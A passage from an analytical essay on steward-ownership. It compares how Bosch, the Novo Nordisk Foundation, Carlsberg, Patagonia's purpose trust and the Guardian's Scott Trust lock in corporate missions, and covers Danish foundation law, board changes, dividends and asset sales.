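Bosch says its ownership structure lets it plan for the long term and make large upfront investments. It has some evidence for this. About 82,000 of its employees, a fifth of the total, work in research and development. It has invested about €3 billion in chip factories in Dresden and Reutlingen in recent years and is spending about $2 billion on another in California. It also recently bought a heating and air-conditioning business, the largest acquisition in its history. But listed companies also make investments like these, and only studies of many firms can show whether foundation-owned companies invest more. The claim that the structure prevents hostile takeovers is stronger, because it follows directly from who holds the votes.

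Cools and Bueken criticize steward-ownership in general because managers can end up answering to themselves. This partly applies to Bosch, whose senior managers belong to the partnership that controls the votes and can't be removed by any outside investor. Kögel and Berg write that if a charity owns a company but stays out of the business completely, there may be dangerous gaps in the control of the company's managers. Their solution is to give control to a separate body, as Bosch does, but that body then needs oversight too. At Bosch, the main safeguards are the partners who come from other companies and the employees' seats on the supervisory board.

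The change of chief executive in 2026 suggests that such a closed group can still replace a leader quickly. In October 2025, Bosch renewed Hartung's contract until 2031, but he left at the end of June 2026, after a slump in profits in 2025. More and Orusov call the change unexpected in *Bosch names Christian Fischer as CEO in unexpected leadership change*. It is unclear whether anyone pushed him out. Bosch said that he was leaving at his own request, "in close consultation and agreement with the shareholders". The Industrietreuhand, where Hartung was a partner, held 93% of the shareholder votes.

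## Novo Nordisk: a controlling foundation under state supervision

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, which sells insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. A state agency supervises the foundation. Robert Bosch avoided the legal form of a foundation because he did not want this kind of supervision. The board of the Novo Nordisk Foundation needs official permission to change the foundation's charter, but it did not need permission to replace the company's chair and independent directors, which it did within a few weeks in the autumn of 2025.

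### Two share classes and a holding company

The company sold shares to the public long before the present foundation existed. According to Copenhagen Business School (2023), Novo listed its B shares in Copenhagen in 1974 and in 1981 became the first Scandinavian company on the New York Stock Exchange. In 1989 the Novo Foundation merged with the foundations behind Nordisk, another Danish insulin maker, to form the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

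The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds its controlling shares through a company, Novo Holdings. Under the charter it adopted in September 2024, the foundation is that company's sole shareholder. Novo Holdings owns A shares in Novo Nordisk and in Novonesis, which makes enzymes and other biological products. Outside investors buy B shares, which carry fewer votes for the same amount of capital.

Suppose Marlow Filters, the invented company from earlier sections, has 100 shares. A foundation holds 20 A shares with ten votes each, and investors hold 80 B shares with one vote each. The foundation has supplied a fifth of the capital but has 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%. If Marlow doubles its capital by selling 100 new B shares, the foundation still has 200 of 380 votes, or 53%. It would lose its majority only once Marlow had sold 120 new B shares in total. Two share classes therefore let a company raise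 a great deal of money before its foundation loses control.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter protects each link in this chain. The foundation may never sell its shares in Novo Holdings. It must prevent Novo Holdings from issuing so many new shares that the foundation loses its majority, and from selling any A shares in the two operating companies. It may buy and sell B shares much more freely. The board must also build up reserves, partly so that the foundation can keep control of the companies by buying new shares when they raise capital.

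But the charter lets the foundation give up control of Novo Nordisk or Novonesis in a merger or a sale of new shares if its board considers this necessary to keep the business internationally competitive. The state's foundation authority and two thirds of the board must agree, and the foundation must still try to keep "material influence". This exception could apply to a healthy company that needs a merger to keep up with its rivals, whereas the Carl Zeiss Foundation's applies only when a company's existence is threatened.

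### A business that is part of the purpose

The charter gives the foundation four purposes:

1. to give a "stable basis" to the business and research of Novo Nordisk, Novonesis and any other company in which Novo Holdings has a large stake or influence;
2. to support medical research, including research on hormones and metabolism;
3. to support the work of research hospitals on diabetes in Denmark;
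4. to support other scientific, humanitarian and social causes.

The business is therefore one of the foundation's purposes as well as its source of income. Bosch divides these two roles between a charity and a partnership, but at Novo Nordisk one board is responsible for both. If the company wants to keep cash for a new factory and the foundation wants it for diabetes research, the foundation's directors have to weigh two of its purposes against each other, and the charter doesn't rank them.

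None of the four purposes mentions the price of insulin or patients' access to it, and neither do the objects in Novo Nordisk's own articles. Novo Nordisk (2024) gives those objects as developing, making and selling pharmaceutical and medical products, and adds that the company "strives" to act in a financially, environmentally and socially responsible way. A patient who cannot afford the company's drugs would find little in either document to rely on.

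The foundation's charter requires it to vote against any proposal to narrow the objects in Novo Nordisk's articles, unless two thirds of the foundation's board and the Danish authorities have approved the change. That would make it hard for the company to formally renounce drug research. It probably wouldn't stop the company from closing a research programme or withdrawing an unprofitable type of insulin, because it could do either without changing its articles.

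In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg distinguish two reasons for a nonprofit to control a company. Some nonprofits want the company itself to pursue a social aim, such as employing disadvantaged people, while others want it to earn money for charitable work elsewhere. Eldar and Ørberg place Novo Nordisk among the companies controlled for the second reason, and reject the view that such companies are driven by purpose. They argue that these companies maximise the value of their cash flows much as their competitors do, and suit a charity because patents and steady demand for essential medicines bring in money even when financial markets are weak.

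If that is right, the main risk to the mission lies in the foundation. The company could keep its profits year after year while the grants shrink, without anyone breaking a promise about how it makes or sells drugs. The charter's wording adds to the risk, because a board that left all the profits in the company could say it was providing a stable basis for the business.

### What Danish law adds

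American tax law makes it difficult for most private foundations to control a large company, but Denmark has a statute for foundations that control companies. The current text, in Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, defines an enterprise foundation by its lack of owners. The founder must irrevocably give up the assets, a board independent of the founder must control them, and nobody outside the foundation can own them.

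Several other provisions turn this into an asset lock. Founders, directors and auditors can receive no more than customary pay, and the state can reduce directors' fees it finds too high. Anyone who receives an unlawful payment and should have known it was unlawful must return it with interest. A charter can give the founder's relatives priority for grants, but only those alive at the founding and one generation born later. The founder and close relatives cannot form a majority of the board without official consent.

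The foundation has no owners to elect its directors, so they elect each other. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter provides for six to twelve directors chosen this way, who serve one-year terms and can be re-elected until they turn 75. At least two must have a medical or scientific background. A new director needs two thirds of the votes of these existing directors. Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Who are we?* puts their current number at six, so four of them can choose a newcomer. Employees elect three more directors, who have no part in choosing the others.

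Danish law partly addresses Cools and Bueken's worry that managers might in effect choose their own overseers. Managers and directors of a foundation-controlled company may not appoint members of the foundation's board, and the foundation's chair normally may not work as an executive of the company. At Bosch, by contrast, the chief executive has belonged to the partnership that holds the votes. But Danish law does allow the foundation's chair to chair the company's board as well, which became important at Novo Nordisk in 2025.

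The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, supervises enterprise foundations. It can demand information, order a board to comply with the law or the charter, and appoint investigators at the foundation's expense. It can remove a director who is bankrupt, has acted disgracefully or has proved unfit. Auditors must report significant breaches to the agency immediately. A foundation's board also needs the agency's consent before taking any extraordinary step that might make the charter impossible to follow or endanger the foundation's existence.

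The agency can also act when a foundation hoards money. Eldar and Ørberg describe a foundation that had earned large returns for years but given nothing to its beneficiaries, arguing that fierce competition forced it to strengthen its businesses first. The agency pointed to the accumulated surpluses and directed the foundation to start making distributions. In another case, a foundation owned all the shares of a company that had distributed only 6% of its surplus, and only half of that went to the foundation's stated purposes. The foundation cited the company's investments and its direct donations. The agency replied that the foundation should have used its power as a shareholder to obtain more.

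Bosch's charity has no vote on the company's dividend, so it could not follow an order like that. The Danish cases suggest that the Novo Nordisk Foundation could not use the needs of the business indefinitely as a reason to neglect its grants.

Eldar and Ørberg explain, however, that European foundation authorities check whether a foundation obeys the law and its charter, and cannot overturn the business decisions of the company it controls. If Novo Nordisk raised a drug's price or closed a laboratory, the Danish Business Authority could not reverse the decision merely because it was unwise. Donors can sue a Danish foundation that fails to pursue its purpose, but litigation is expensive, so they would usually complain to the agency instead. Because many of the founders who gave the original shares are also dead, enforcement depends mostly on the agency.

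### When the authorities let a purpose change

Under section 89 of the Danish statute, a foundation's board proposes a change to its charter and the Business Authority decides whether to allow it. If the change affects the foundation's purposes or its grants, the Business Authority also needs the consent of Civilstyrelsen, the agency that oversees Denmark's non-commercial foundations. These rules apply even if the charter gives the board the power to amend it.

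According to the explanatory notes to Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026), a bill before the Danish parliament, this double check is meant to protect the founder's wishes by weighing them against the commercial case for the change.

Section 89 doesn't list the grounds for consent, so agencies and appeal bodies have had to develop them. Civilstyrelsen used to allow a new purpose only if the old one had become impossible or clearly unsuitable. According to NJORD Law Firm's *Erhvervsankenævnet underkender Civilstyrelsens praksis for vedtægtsændringer*, an appeals board rejected that practice in May 2018. It held that unsuitability is enough if the change is consistent with the founder's will. But Ørberg (2022) concluded in a doctoral thesis that the starting point is still impossibility or a heightened degree of unsuitability, so it is uncertain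 how far the ruling relaxed the test.

A foundation chartered to fund sanatoriums for a disease that pills can now cure could change its purpose under either test. A foundation that supports a hospital which now gets ample public money would have a reasonable case under the looser test and a doubtful one under the stricter test. A foundation whose directors had simply come to prefer climate research to medicine should fail both. This last case matters most for a mission lock, because the stewards could still pursue the founder's purpose but no longer want to.

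The state can also change a charter against the board's wishes if a clause is unworkable or clearly unsuitable. This helps fix outdated rules, but it means a founder has to trust future officials as well as future directors.

Under the bill, a foundation would need permission from only the Business Authority, rather than two agencies, to change its purpose. *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (Lidegaard, 2026), the minister's statement introducing the bill in June, presents it mainly as a way to reduce burdens on enterprise foundations. The ministry argues that the Business Authority already weighs the founder's wishes against commercial needs, and that a second review slows decisions. As introduced, the bill would also write the grounds for changes into section 89. The Business Authority could allow a new purpose if the old one was impossible or difficult to follow, or had become unsuitable. Other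 changes would have to be necessary or expedient, and in the foundation's interest.

The new text would be clearer than the current one, and its wording is closer to the 2018 ruling than to Civilstyrelsen's older practice. It would also leave decisions about the founder's wishes to a single agency within the business ministry.

For the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the current law and the charter together produce the following requirements.

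| Decision | Vote on the foundation's board | Official consent |
|---|---|---|
| Change the foundation's purposes | unanimous | Business Authority and Civilstyrelsen |
| Change most other parts of its charter | two thirds | Business Authority |
| Give up control of Novo Nordisk in a merger or share issue | two thirds | Business Authority |
| Support narrower objects for Novo Nordisk | two thirds | Danish authorities |
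| Replace Novo Nordisk's directors, through Novo Holdings | simple majority | none |

A single director can block a change of purpose, which protects the purpose more strongly than any shareholder supermajority would. Yet choosing the company's directors, the decision that most affects the company in the short term, requires the least agreement.

### The board change of 2025

Demand for Wegovy and the related diabetes drug Ozempic made Novo Nordisk one of Europe's most valuable companies. Its share price then fell steeply from mid-2024 as an American competitor, Eli Lilly, gained ground. In May 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave, citing market difficulties, the fall in the share price and the foundation's wishes. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had run Novo Nordisk until 2016, began attending board meetings as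 an observer.

Maziar Mike Doustdar took over as chief executive in August. In September the company announced plans to cut about 9,000 jobs (more than a tenth of its workforce), roughly 5,000 of them in Denmark. As at Bosch, foundation ownership did not prevent large job cuts. The foundation's charter commits it to a stable basis for the business, which does not mean stable employment.

In October the foundation and the company's board disagreed openly about the board's membership. The directors proposed adding some new members with relevant skills and keeping some existing ones for continuity. The foundation wanted a much larger change immediately. The chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would step down. At an extraordinary shareholders' meeting in November, the foundation's candidates replaced them, and Sørensen, the foundation's chair, also became chair of the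 company.

The foundation made a commercial case for the change, with Sørensen arguing that the old board had been too slow to recognise how the American market for obesity drugs was changing. A pension fund that loses confidence in a board can sell its shares, but the foundation's charter obliges it to keep the A shares, so replacing the directors was its main remedy.

The departing directors' argument for continuity also had some merit. The company had a new chief executive, was in the middle of a large reorganisation, and was losing most of the directors who knew its recent decisions first-hand. A new board might act faster, but it would have to learn the job during a crisis.

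Outside investors had a different reason to object. Independent directors are supposed to protect them when their interests differ from the controlling owner's. Eldar and Ørberg give the example of dividend timing, since a foundation may want cash for its grants while other shareholders prefer to reinvest, or the reverse. The investors had too few votes to keep the departing directors. The new chair also led the foundation that was meant to oversee him, so if it were dissatisfied with the company's board, it would have to judge its own chair's work.

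These investors shared the foundation's interest in a recovery, and Eldar and Ørberg note that a foundation and outside shareholders usually agree that a company like this should maximise profit. The investors and the foundation disagreed about who should lead the recovery and how quickly.

The episode is good evidence that a controlling foundation can overrule a company's board. An activist investor at a company with scattered shareholders would have had to win over many of them first. The foundation had enough votes to decide the outcome, which probably explains why the directors left without a contest. It did not have to change its charter or get any agency's approval for the decision.

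The foundation's intervention is much weaker evidence that a foundation will defend a mission that costs money. It acted because the company was losing ground commercially, and success would increase both the value of its shares and the money available for grants. The same votes would have let it remove directors for charging too much for insulin, or for refusing to charge more. A foundation's choice between these would depend on its directors and how they interpret its purposes.

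### How the Carlsberg Foundation loosened its lock

A foundation can lawfully relax a founder's rule when the business outgrows it, as happened at the Danish brewer Carlsberg. Its founder, J.C. Jacobsen, set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and the foundation still controls the company. The foundation's charter used to require it to hold a minimum stake in the company's capital, which protected its control but limited the company's growth. If a foundation must own at least half of a company's capital and owns exactly half, it has to buy half of every new share issue. The company can raise from other investors only as much as the foundation can match.

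The Carlsberg foundation's ownership rule became a handicap when large brewers began buying each other. The foundation obtained official consent to relax the rule, which let Carlsberg issue new shares to pay for acquisitions. The foundation kept control with a smaller part of the capital because its shares carry extra votes.

Jacobsen's foundation kept its purposes, and a growing brewer could provide more money for them. But the change made the foundation's control less secure, because once it owned less than half the capital, it needed the extra votes attached to its shares to keep half the votes. The stewards could not make the change without the authorities' consent, but that requirement gave no protection against a change that both considered good for the business.

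## Patagonia: voting shares held by a purpose trust

Since September 2022, a private purpose trust has held all the voting shares in Patagonia, an American outdoor clothing company. The founder's family chooses the trust's leaders, and an independent "protector" is responsible for holding them to the trust's purpose. No public agency supervises the trust, whereas the Danish Business Authority supervises the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

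### The transfer of 2022

Yvon Chouinard, a climber who made his own equipment, founded Patagonia in 1973. In 2017 Forbes put him on its list of billionaires, which was "a nightmare come true" for him, according to *How Patagonia founder Yvon Chouinard decided to give away his billions* (Gelles, 2025). About three years later, his family asked a few colleagues to design a structure that would protect the company's purpose and release more money for environmental work.

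In *Earth is now our only shareholder*, Chouinard (2022) explained why he rejected the two usual options for Patagonia. If he sold the company and donated the money, a new owner might drop its values or its staff. He expected investors to press for short-term gains if he listed it on a stock exchange.

According to Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years* (2022), the Chouinard family transferred all the voting stock, 2% of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98%, all nonvoting stock, went to the Holdfast Collective, a group of nonprofits that fund environmental work.

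The trust elects Patagonia's directors and must approve any change to the company's charter, which includes its purpose, "We're in business to save our home planet", and its promise to give 1% of sales to environmental groups. As the only voting shareholder, the trust would normally also have to approve a merger or a sale of the whole business. Patagonia told Fast Company Middle East (*Patagonia reinvents itself again*) that the trust can dismiss the chief executive if the board fails to, and that it can never sell its stock.

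Holdfast receives 98 cents of every dollar that Patagonia pays in dividends, and the trust receives the other two. Manelli and colleagues explain that the trust can spend its share only on furthering Patagonia's purpose. As a 501(c)(4) organization, named after a section of the American tax code, Holdfast can support political candidates as well as make grants.

Like Bosch's charity, Holdfast has no vote on how much it receives. The company said its board would set the dividend after considering "many factors, including the company's future needs" (Barrett, 2022, *Patagonia’s founding family gave away company profits*). The promise to give 1% of sales is firmer because it doesn't depend on profit or the board's judgement. Patagonia (2026) reports revenue of $1.47 billion for the year to April 2025, so the promise was worth about $15 million that year.

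### What the family kept

The Chouinards gave up their claim to the profits but kept most of their influence. They elect and oversee the trust's leadership, sit on Patagonia's board and guide Holdfast's giving. Barrett concluded that the family retained "strong control" of the company. According to the Kenan Institute, a business research centre, the family and a small group of close advisers oversee the trust.

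Much like Bosch, Patagonia separates votes from money, but one family guides both the trust, which holds the votes, and Holdfast, which receives the money. If the family wanted to change the company's purpose, Holdfast would probably not object, and it has no vote in the trust's decision.

Critics also objected to how little tax the family paid. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website about advocacy groups, cites Bloomberg's estimates that Chouinard owed $17.5 million on the shares he transferred and could have owed $700 million if he had sold the company, then worth about $3 billion. InfluenceWatch describes the larger sum as estate and gift tax, but a sale would normally incur capital gains tax. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, capital gains tax on $3 billion would be $714 million, which fits the estimate.

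A sale would have left the family with about $2.3 billion after tax. They gave up that money by transferring the company instead, and donors normally get no income tax deduction for a gift to a 501(c)(4). Chouinard said he did not sell because he could not be sure a buyer would keep the company's values.

The objection about political influence is harder to answer. Experts cited in Northeastern University's *The Hidden Downside for Democracy in the Patagonia Sale* argue that Chouinard exchanged a personal fortune for substantial political power, which may be good for the environment but bad for democracy. People with opposing goals can use the same method. Fortune (2022) compared Chouinard with Barre Seid, another wealthy business owner, whose political interests reportedly include funding climate change denial.

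### How a trust works without beneficiaries

Courts traditionally refused to uphold most purpose trusts because no beneficiary could ask a judge to enforce them. The main exception was charitable trusts, which a public official can enforce, in America usually the state's attorney general. Many American states now also allow non-charitable purpose trusts if someone has the power to enforce them. The founder can name this enforcer, often called a trust protector, in the trust document. Under the model law that many states have adopted, a court can appoint one if the founder does not.

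Purpose trusts have worked well for narrow purposes, such as looking after a pet or a family cemetery. A protector can easily check whether the trustees are caring for a pet, but it is much harder to check whether a clothing company is protecting the environment.

Suppose the founder of Marlow Filters, the invented company, had put its voting shares in a trust for "safe water for people who lack it". If the company began to favour hotels over villages, the villagers still could not sue, but the protector could. The protector would have to rely on the same vague wording as a shareholder of a public benefit corporation, but would have no financial reason to prefer the hotels. If the trustees could dismiss the protector, though, the case might never reach a court.

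A founder who wants a permanent lock needs a state that puts no time limit on purpose trusts, such as Delaware. The model law's limit is normally 21 years, which is too short for a company that might last a century.

An irrevocable trust can still be open to amendment. "Irrevocable" means the founder cannot cancel the trust and take the property back, but the trust document may allow the founder, the trustees or the protector to change its terms. It may also bar them from changing the purpose. The trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, has one clause headed "Irrevocable Trust" and another headed "Amendment".

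Most of the statutes give no guidance on how to govern a trust that controls a business, according to The Race to the Bottom's *Patagonia Founder Preserving Company Values, Protecting Nature, and Setting Precedent* (2022). This makes the wording of each trust document more important. Manelli and colleagues count at least 50 American companies under this kind of ownership. One of them is the Organically Grown Company, whose trust agreement spells out the trustees' duties. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is also a purpose trust.

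### Public and private terms

When Patagonia announced the main features of its trust in 2022, it did not publish the trust agreement. Fifty by Fifty (2022), an initiative that promotes employee ownership, responded with questions, including whether the trustees could sell to a cooperative that would be a better steward and what would happen if family members lost interest or clashed with the company's managers.

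| Question | What Patagonia announced | What the announcement left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the trust's leaders? | The Chouinard family | Who will choose them if the family dies out or withdraws |
| Who can change the company's purpose? | Only with the trust's approval | How many trustees must agree, and what limits bind them |
| Can the trust sell its shares? | Never | Whether anyone can amend that ban, and whether it covers a sale of the brand |
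| Who enforces the trust's purpose? | An independent protector | Who the protector is, and who can replace them |
| Can the founder undo the transfer? | No, it is irrevocable | Whether anyone can amend the trust agreement |

Under the announced terms, Patagonia has a strong lock against an outside buyer. Unlike at Allbirds, no investor has a vote, and no trustee can keep the proceeds of a sale. But the announcement left out most of the terms that would restrain the trustees themselves.

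### Dividends, job cuts and emissions

In 2022 Patagonia projected that it would pay a dividend of roughly $100 million a year, "depending on the health of the business". By November 2025 it had provided $180 million to Holdfast, according to SGB Media. That averages $60 million a year over the three years since the transfer, or nearer $70 million if the figure covers only the period to April 2025, when the company's financial year ended. Both averages are well below the projection, though the board had promised no fixed amount.

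If Chouinard had sold the company and donated the $2.3 billion left after tax to a fund that spent 4% of it each year, environmental causes would have received $92 million annually. By these rough figures, a sale could have raised at least as much money so far. The case for the trust therefore depends largely on how Patagonia behaves and whether a buyer would have run it differently.

The new structure did not prevent job losses. In June 2024 the company told 90 remote customer service staff to move to within 60 miles of one of seven metropolitan areas or leave with severance pay, Retail Dive reported. Only four chose to move, according to Business Insider. Corley Kenna, a Patagonia executive, told Fortune (2024) that the company was overstaffed and had been open with employees about the change. Later that year Patagonia cut another 41 jobs at its headquarters, about 1% of its workforce.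 Chief executive Ryan Gellert said the company was still profitable but performing below expectations, according to SGB Media.

Patagonia had also cut jobs under family ownership. Chouinard called a round of layoffs in 1991 "the single darkest day in the company's history". His 2022 statement promised that the company would "keep doing its best to be a great employer", but the purpose the trust protects concerns the planet.

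Patagonia has been unusually frank about its environmental record. Patagonia (2025) announced its first comprehensive report on its impact, which Kenna called "a transparency tool, not a victory lap". Lichtenberg (2025) summarises the results in *Patagonia founder Yvon Chouinard says he’s ‘working harder than an 87-year-old should’*. In 2024 only 39% of the factories that make its products paid a living wage, and another 29% paid at least four fifths of one. But by spring 2025 the company had removed the long-lasting pollutants known as "forever chemicals" from all new products.

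Nearly 99% of Patagonia's greenhouse gas emissions come from its supply chain and other activities outside its own operations, mostly from making textiles. The company aims to reach net zero emissions by 2040, but says cutting emissions on this scale is expensive and difficult to do alone. Gellert called Patagonia "a paradox" because it exists to protect the planet, but every product it makes uses up natural resources.

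That paradox makes it hard to say what would breach the trust's purpose. If Patagonia sold twice as many jackets, it could pay Holdfast more but would probably also cause more emissions. The trustees could defend fast growth, slow growth or none as a way to save the planet. An annual limit on emissions would have given the protector something definite to enforce, but the announced terms of the trust do not mention one. The company's climate target is a policy that its board approved.

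### Four years with the founder on the board

Patagonia has continued to take political positions that many clothing companies would avoid. In July 2026 President Trump announced that he was cutting Bears Ears, a protected area in Utah, by about 91%, and Patagonia sued his administration. In November the company's *Statement on Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* opposed a Senate bill on construction permits, arguing that the bill could expand drilling and mining on public land. But Patagonia had also sued over Bears Ears in 2017, when the Chouinards still owned the company, so the trust may have made no difference.

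It would be a better test if the board wanted to abandon an expensive commitment and the trust refused. That conflict is unlikely while the same family is so prominent in both the board and the trust. In March 2026, Patagonia announced that Claire Chouinard, the founder's daughter, would replace Charles Conn as chair of the board. Two former executives of large retailers joined the board at the same time. Four of the 11 directors are Chouinards, including Yvon and his wife Malinda, and at least two others have known Yvon for decades.

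Claire Chouinard's appointment shows that the company can pass leadership to a second generation without passing on the wealth, but also how much the family still matters. Under the Purpose Foundation's definition of steward-ownership, stewards cannot leave control to their heirs. The Chouinards' heirs may still inherit the power to choose who votes the voting shares, although they will not inherit the shares themselves.

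The first four years are good evidence that the family gave up the money, because $180 million that could have gone to them went to Holdfast. They are weak evidence that the trust can protect the mission from its own stewards, because Chouinard was still working on the company's products at 87, and colleagues who disagree about the company's purpose can ask him what he meant. After his death, they will have to rely on the trust agreement and on how the trustees the family chooses next interpret it. If those trustees lost interest in the purpose, the protector would have to enforce it, and the 2022 announcement does not explain who could replace a protector who had also lost interest.

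## The Guardian: the Scott Trust

John Scott created the Scott Trust, which owns the publisher of the Guardian, in 1936 to protect his family's newspaper. He died decades ago, so the trust can show what happens when nobody can ask the founder what he meant. Its later members have changed its legal form twice and sold many of its businesses, including another national newspaper.

### From a family firm to a company

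John Scott's father, C.P. Scott, edited the Manchester Guardian for 57 years. He bought the paper in 1907 and promised to run it for public benefit, not private gain. That promise depended on the family keeping the paper. When C.P. Scott and his son Edward died in quick succession, the family faced death duties, a tax on estates that could have forced them to sell it.

In *Witness Statement of Dame Elizabeth Forgan OBE*, Forgan (2011), then chair of the Scott Trust, told a public inquiry into the British press that John Scott gave up the family's financial interest and put all his shares into a trust. He did this so that no future proprietor could change the paper's liberal editorial line. The trust deed required the company to "be carried on as nearly as may be upon the same principles" as before. At the time of the inquiry, this was still the only instruction the trust gave to a new editor.

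The trustees dissolved and re-formed the trust in 1948. The online encyclopedia Surf Wiki attributes this to a belief that the terms of the original deed had made the trust liable to tax. From then on, the trustees appointed new members themselves.

In the trust's second restructuring, in 2008, the trustees moved their shares into a new company, The Scott Trust Limited, became its directors and wound up the old trust. Ponsford (2008), in *Guardian-owning Scott Trust to fold after 72 years*, quotes their explanation that a non-charitable trust has a limited lifespan and a company doesn't. They also mentioned a "hypothetical risk" that future changes to inheritance tax could threaten the paper's independence.

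Patagonia's founder and the Guardian's trustees both wanted permanence, but he chose a trust and they gave theirs up. Both choices make sense because the law on how long a trust can last varies by place, and some American states allow a purpose trust to last forever. The best legal form for a mission lock depends on the country and can change with tax law, so a founder who forbids any change of form may endanger the purpose. But the 2008 change let the Guardian's sitting trustees decide what would bind their successors, and a less committed group could have used it to loosen the rules.

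### What the constitution fixes

The wording of the trust's purpose has changed over time. In 1992 the trustees defined their central objective as securing the Guardian's financial and editorial independence in perpetuity. They added that the Guardian should be a quality national newspaper without party affiliation, remain faithful to its liberal tradition, and operate as an efficient, profit-seeking enterprise.

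According to the trustees' 2008 statement, the new company's constitution contains the core purpose, which "cannot be altered or amended". The company is also subject to an asset lock: it may not pay dividends, no individual may ever benefit personally from the arrangement, and if the company closes, its assets must go to another body with a similar purpose.

The lock on the Scott Trust's purpose may not be absolute. Under the Companies Act 2006, a British company can entrench part of its articles, its internal rules, so that the usual 75% shareholder vote isn't enough to change it. But shareholders can still amend an entrenched rule if they all agree, and a court can also order a change. The Scott Trust set up its company about a year before that provision took effect, so lawyers might dispute how it applies. If it does apply, the company's shareholders could rewrite the purpose by unanimous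 agreement.

Five of the directors hold the Scott Trust's 1,000 shares equally, with no right to benefit from them, according to its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). When one of the five leaves the board, their shares pass immediately to another director. No shareholder could therefore profit personally by selling those shares to a bidder for the Guardian.

The same arrangement leaves few people able to enforce the purpose. The company has no outside shareholders, and unlike a charity or a Danish enterprise foundation, it has no public regulator checking whether it follows its purpose. Readers can complain to the readers' editor, whom only the trust can dismiss, but they have no vote. They do provide nearly two thirds of the Guardian's revenue, though. Many pay voluntarily for a website they could read for free, and they can stop if they think the paper has abandoned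 its principles.

### How the directors and the editor are chosen

The existing directors choose new ones. A committee proposes candidates, and Forgan reported in 2011 that each appointment needed the support of 75% of the existing directors. If that rule still applies, nine of the 12 directors listed in 2025 would have to approve each appointment, and any four could block it.

The Scott Trust's board includes the Guardian's editor-in-chief, one of its journalists and a member of the Scott family. In 2011 the journalists held a ballot for their seat, but the trust treated the result as advisory. The Scott Trust's *Corporate governance* (2018) also lists the Guardian's chief executive as a director. By 2025 the chief executive no longer had a seat, which separated the trust further from the managers it oversees. Most of the outside directors received £14,000 for the year to March 2025, and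 the chair received £68,000.

The trust appoints the editor and generally stays out of editorial decisions. In Forgan's account, the editor came to the board once a year to set out plans and review the past year's performance. The directors' only real sanction was to dismiss the editor. Forgan thought this discouraged directors from meddling and helped an editor who was pursuing a difficult story. With only that sanction, directors can also do little about gradual mission drift, since few boards would dismiss an editor over a slow change of tone.

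The two papers' positions on the invasion of Iraq illustrate this independence. The Guardian opposed the invasion, while the Observer, a Sunday newspaper under the same owner, broadly supported it. In the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications' *Minutes of Evidence* (2008), Paul Myners, then chair of the trust's operating company, Guardian Media Group, said that each editor had reached their own conclusion. He could recall no occasion in his eight years with the group when the trust had felt that an editor's position broke with its traditions.

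Myners was describing his own organisation, but an owner who dictated the line would be unlikely to have two papers taking opposite positions on a war. Their disagreement also shows that the words "liberal tradition" allow a wide range of positions. In a foreword to Scott's (1921) centenary essay, *A Hundred Years*, Forgan acknowledged that liberalism has no agreed definition and that "as heretofore" is ambiguous too. The trust can protect an editor from an owner's politics far more reliably than it can hold the editor to a particular kind of liberalism.

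### A fund that covers the losses

C.P. Scott also warned in his essay that a newspaper "has to pay in the material sense in order to live". For decades the Guardian relied on profits from the group's other businesses. Myners called these businesses "a store of value to support our noble calling". They included local radio stations, regional newspapers and a large stake in Trader Media, which published the car-sales magazine and website Auto Trader.

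The group had sold part of the Trader Media stake by the time Myners gave evidence, and it sold the rest in 2014. These and other sales turned a collection of businesses into an investment fund, the Scott Trust Endowment. The fund was worth £1,246.3 million in March 2025. A year later it was worth £1.35 billion, according to *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation* (Ponsford, 2026).

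The operating company spends more cash than it earns, and the fund covers the difference. That shortfall was £36.5 million in the year to March 2024 and £24.3 million in the year to March 2025, or about 2.9% and 2% of the fund's value at the end of each year. If the shortfall stayed at £24.3 million, the fund would last about 51 years even if its investments earned nothing. If the shortfall rose only with inflation, returns of about 2% a year above inflation would cover it indefinitely.

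Actual returns vary a great deal. The fund's value fell by £28.6 million in the year to March 2025, slightly more than the newspaper's shortfall, so its investments earned roughly nothing after costs and tax. The following year it gained about £100 million. About 39% of its value in March 2025 was in holdings without a quoted market price, such as private equity, which can be hard to sell in a crisis.

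The trust has also separated the people who spend the money from the people who invest it. In 2018 a director of Guardian Media Group chaired the committee that oversaw the fund. The Scott Trust Endowment's *Performance Report* (2025) describes how the fund later became a separate subsidiary of the trust, with its own board. The trust still approves how much capital goes to the newspaper.

A large fund can make managers careless about costs. Myners told the Lords committee that the company largely took the editor's budget "as given", and that the arrangement worked as long as the editor did not become a "trust child" who kept asking for money. The trust's purpose describes the Guardian as a profit-seeking enterprise, which is meant to guard against this, but the Guardian could fit that description for years without making a profit. It now aims to break even, excluding strategic investments.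 It has moved closer to that aim by persuading more readers to pay. Revenue from digital readers rose from £88.2 million in the year to March 2024 to £126 million two years later.

### Two newspapers the purpose did not protect

The Manchester Evening News joined the Scott family's company in 1924, so it was part of the business that John Scott placed in trust in 1936. In the deed, Scott instructed the trustees on how to run the company as a whole, but the 1992 objective named only the Guardian. The Evening News was by then one of the businesses that supported the Guardian, and in March 2010 the group sold it along with its other regional papers, without any change to the trust's core purpose.

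The group bought the Observer, Britain's oldest Sunday newspaper, in 1993. Forgan said in 2011 that it shared the Guardian's values and standards, but not "the specific injunction to perpetuity". The exception became important in 2024, when the trust agreed to sell the paper to Tortoise Media, a loss-making news start-up.

The two sides signed the agreement in December 2024 and completed the sale on 22 April 2025. Tortoise paid in cash and shares. The trust also invested in Tortoise that day, bringing its total stake to 9%, and took a seat on the board. Tortoise promised to protect the Observer's editorial independence and to honour the trust's liberal values and journalistic standards in its editorial code.

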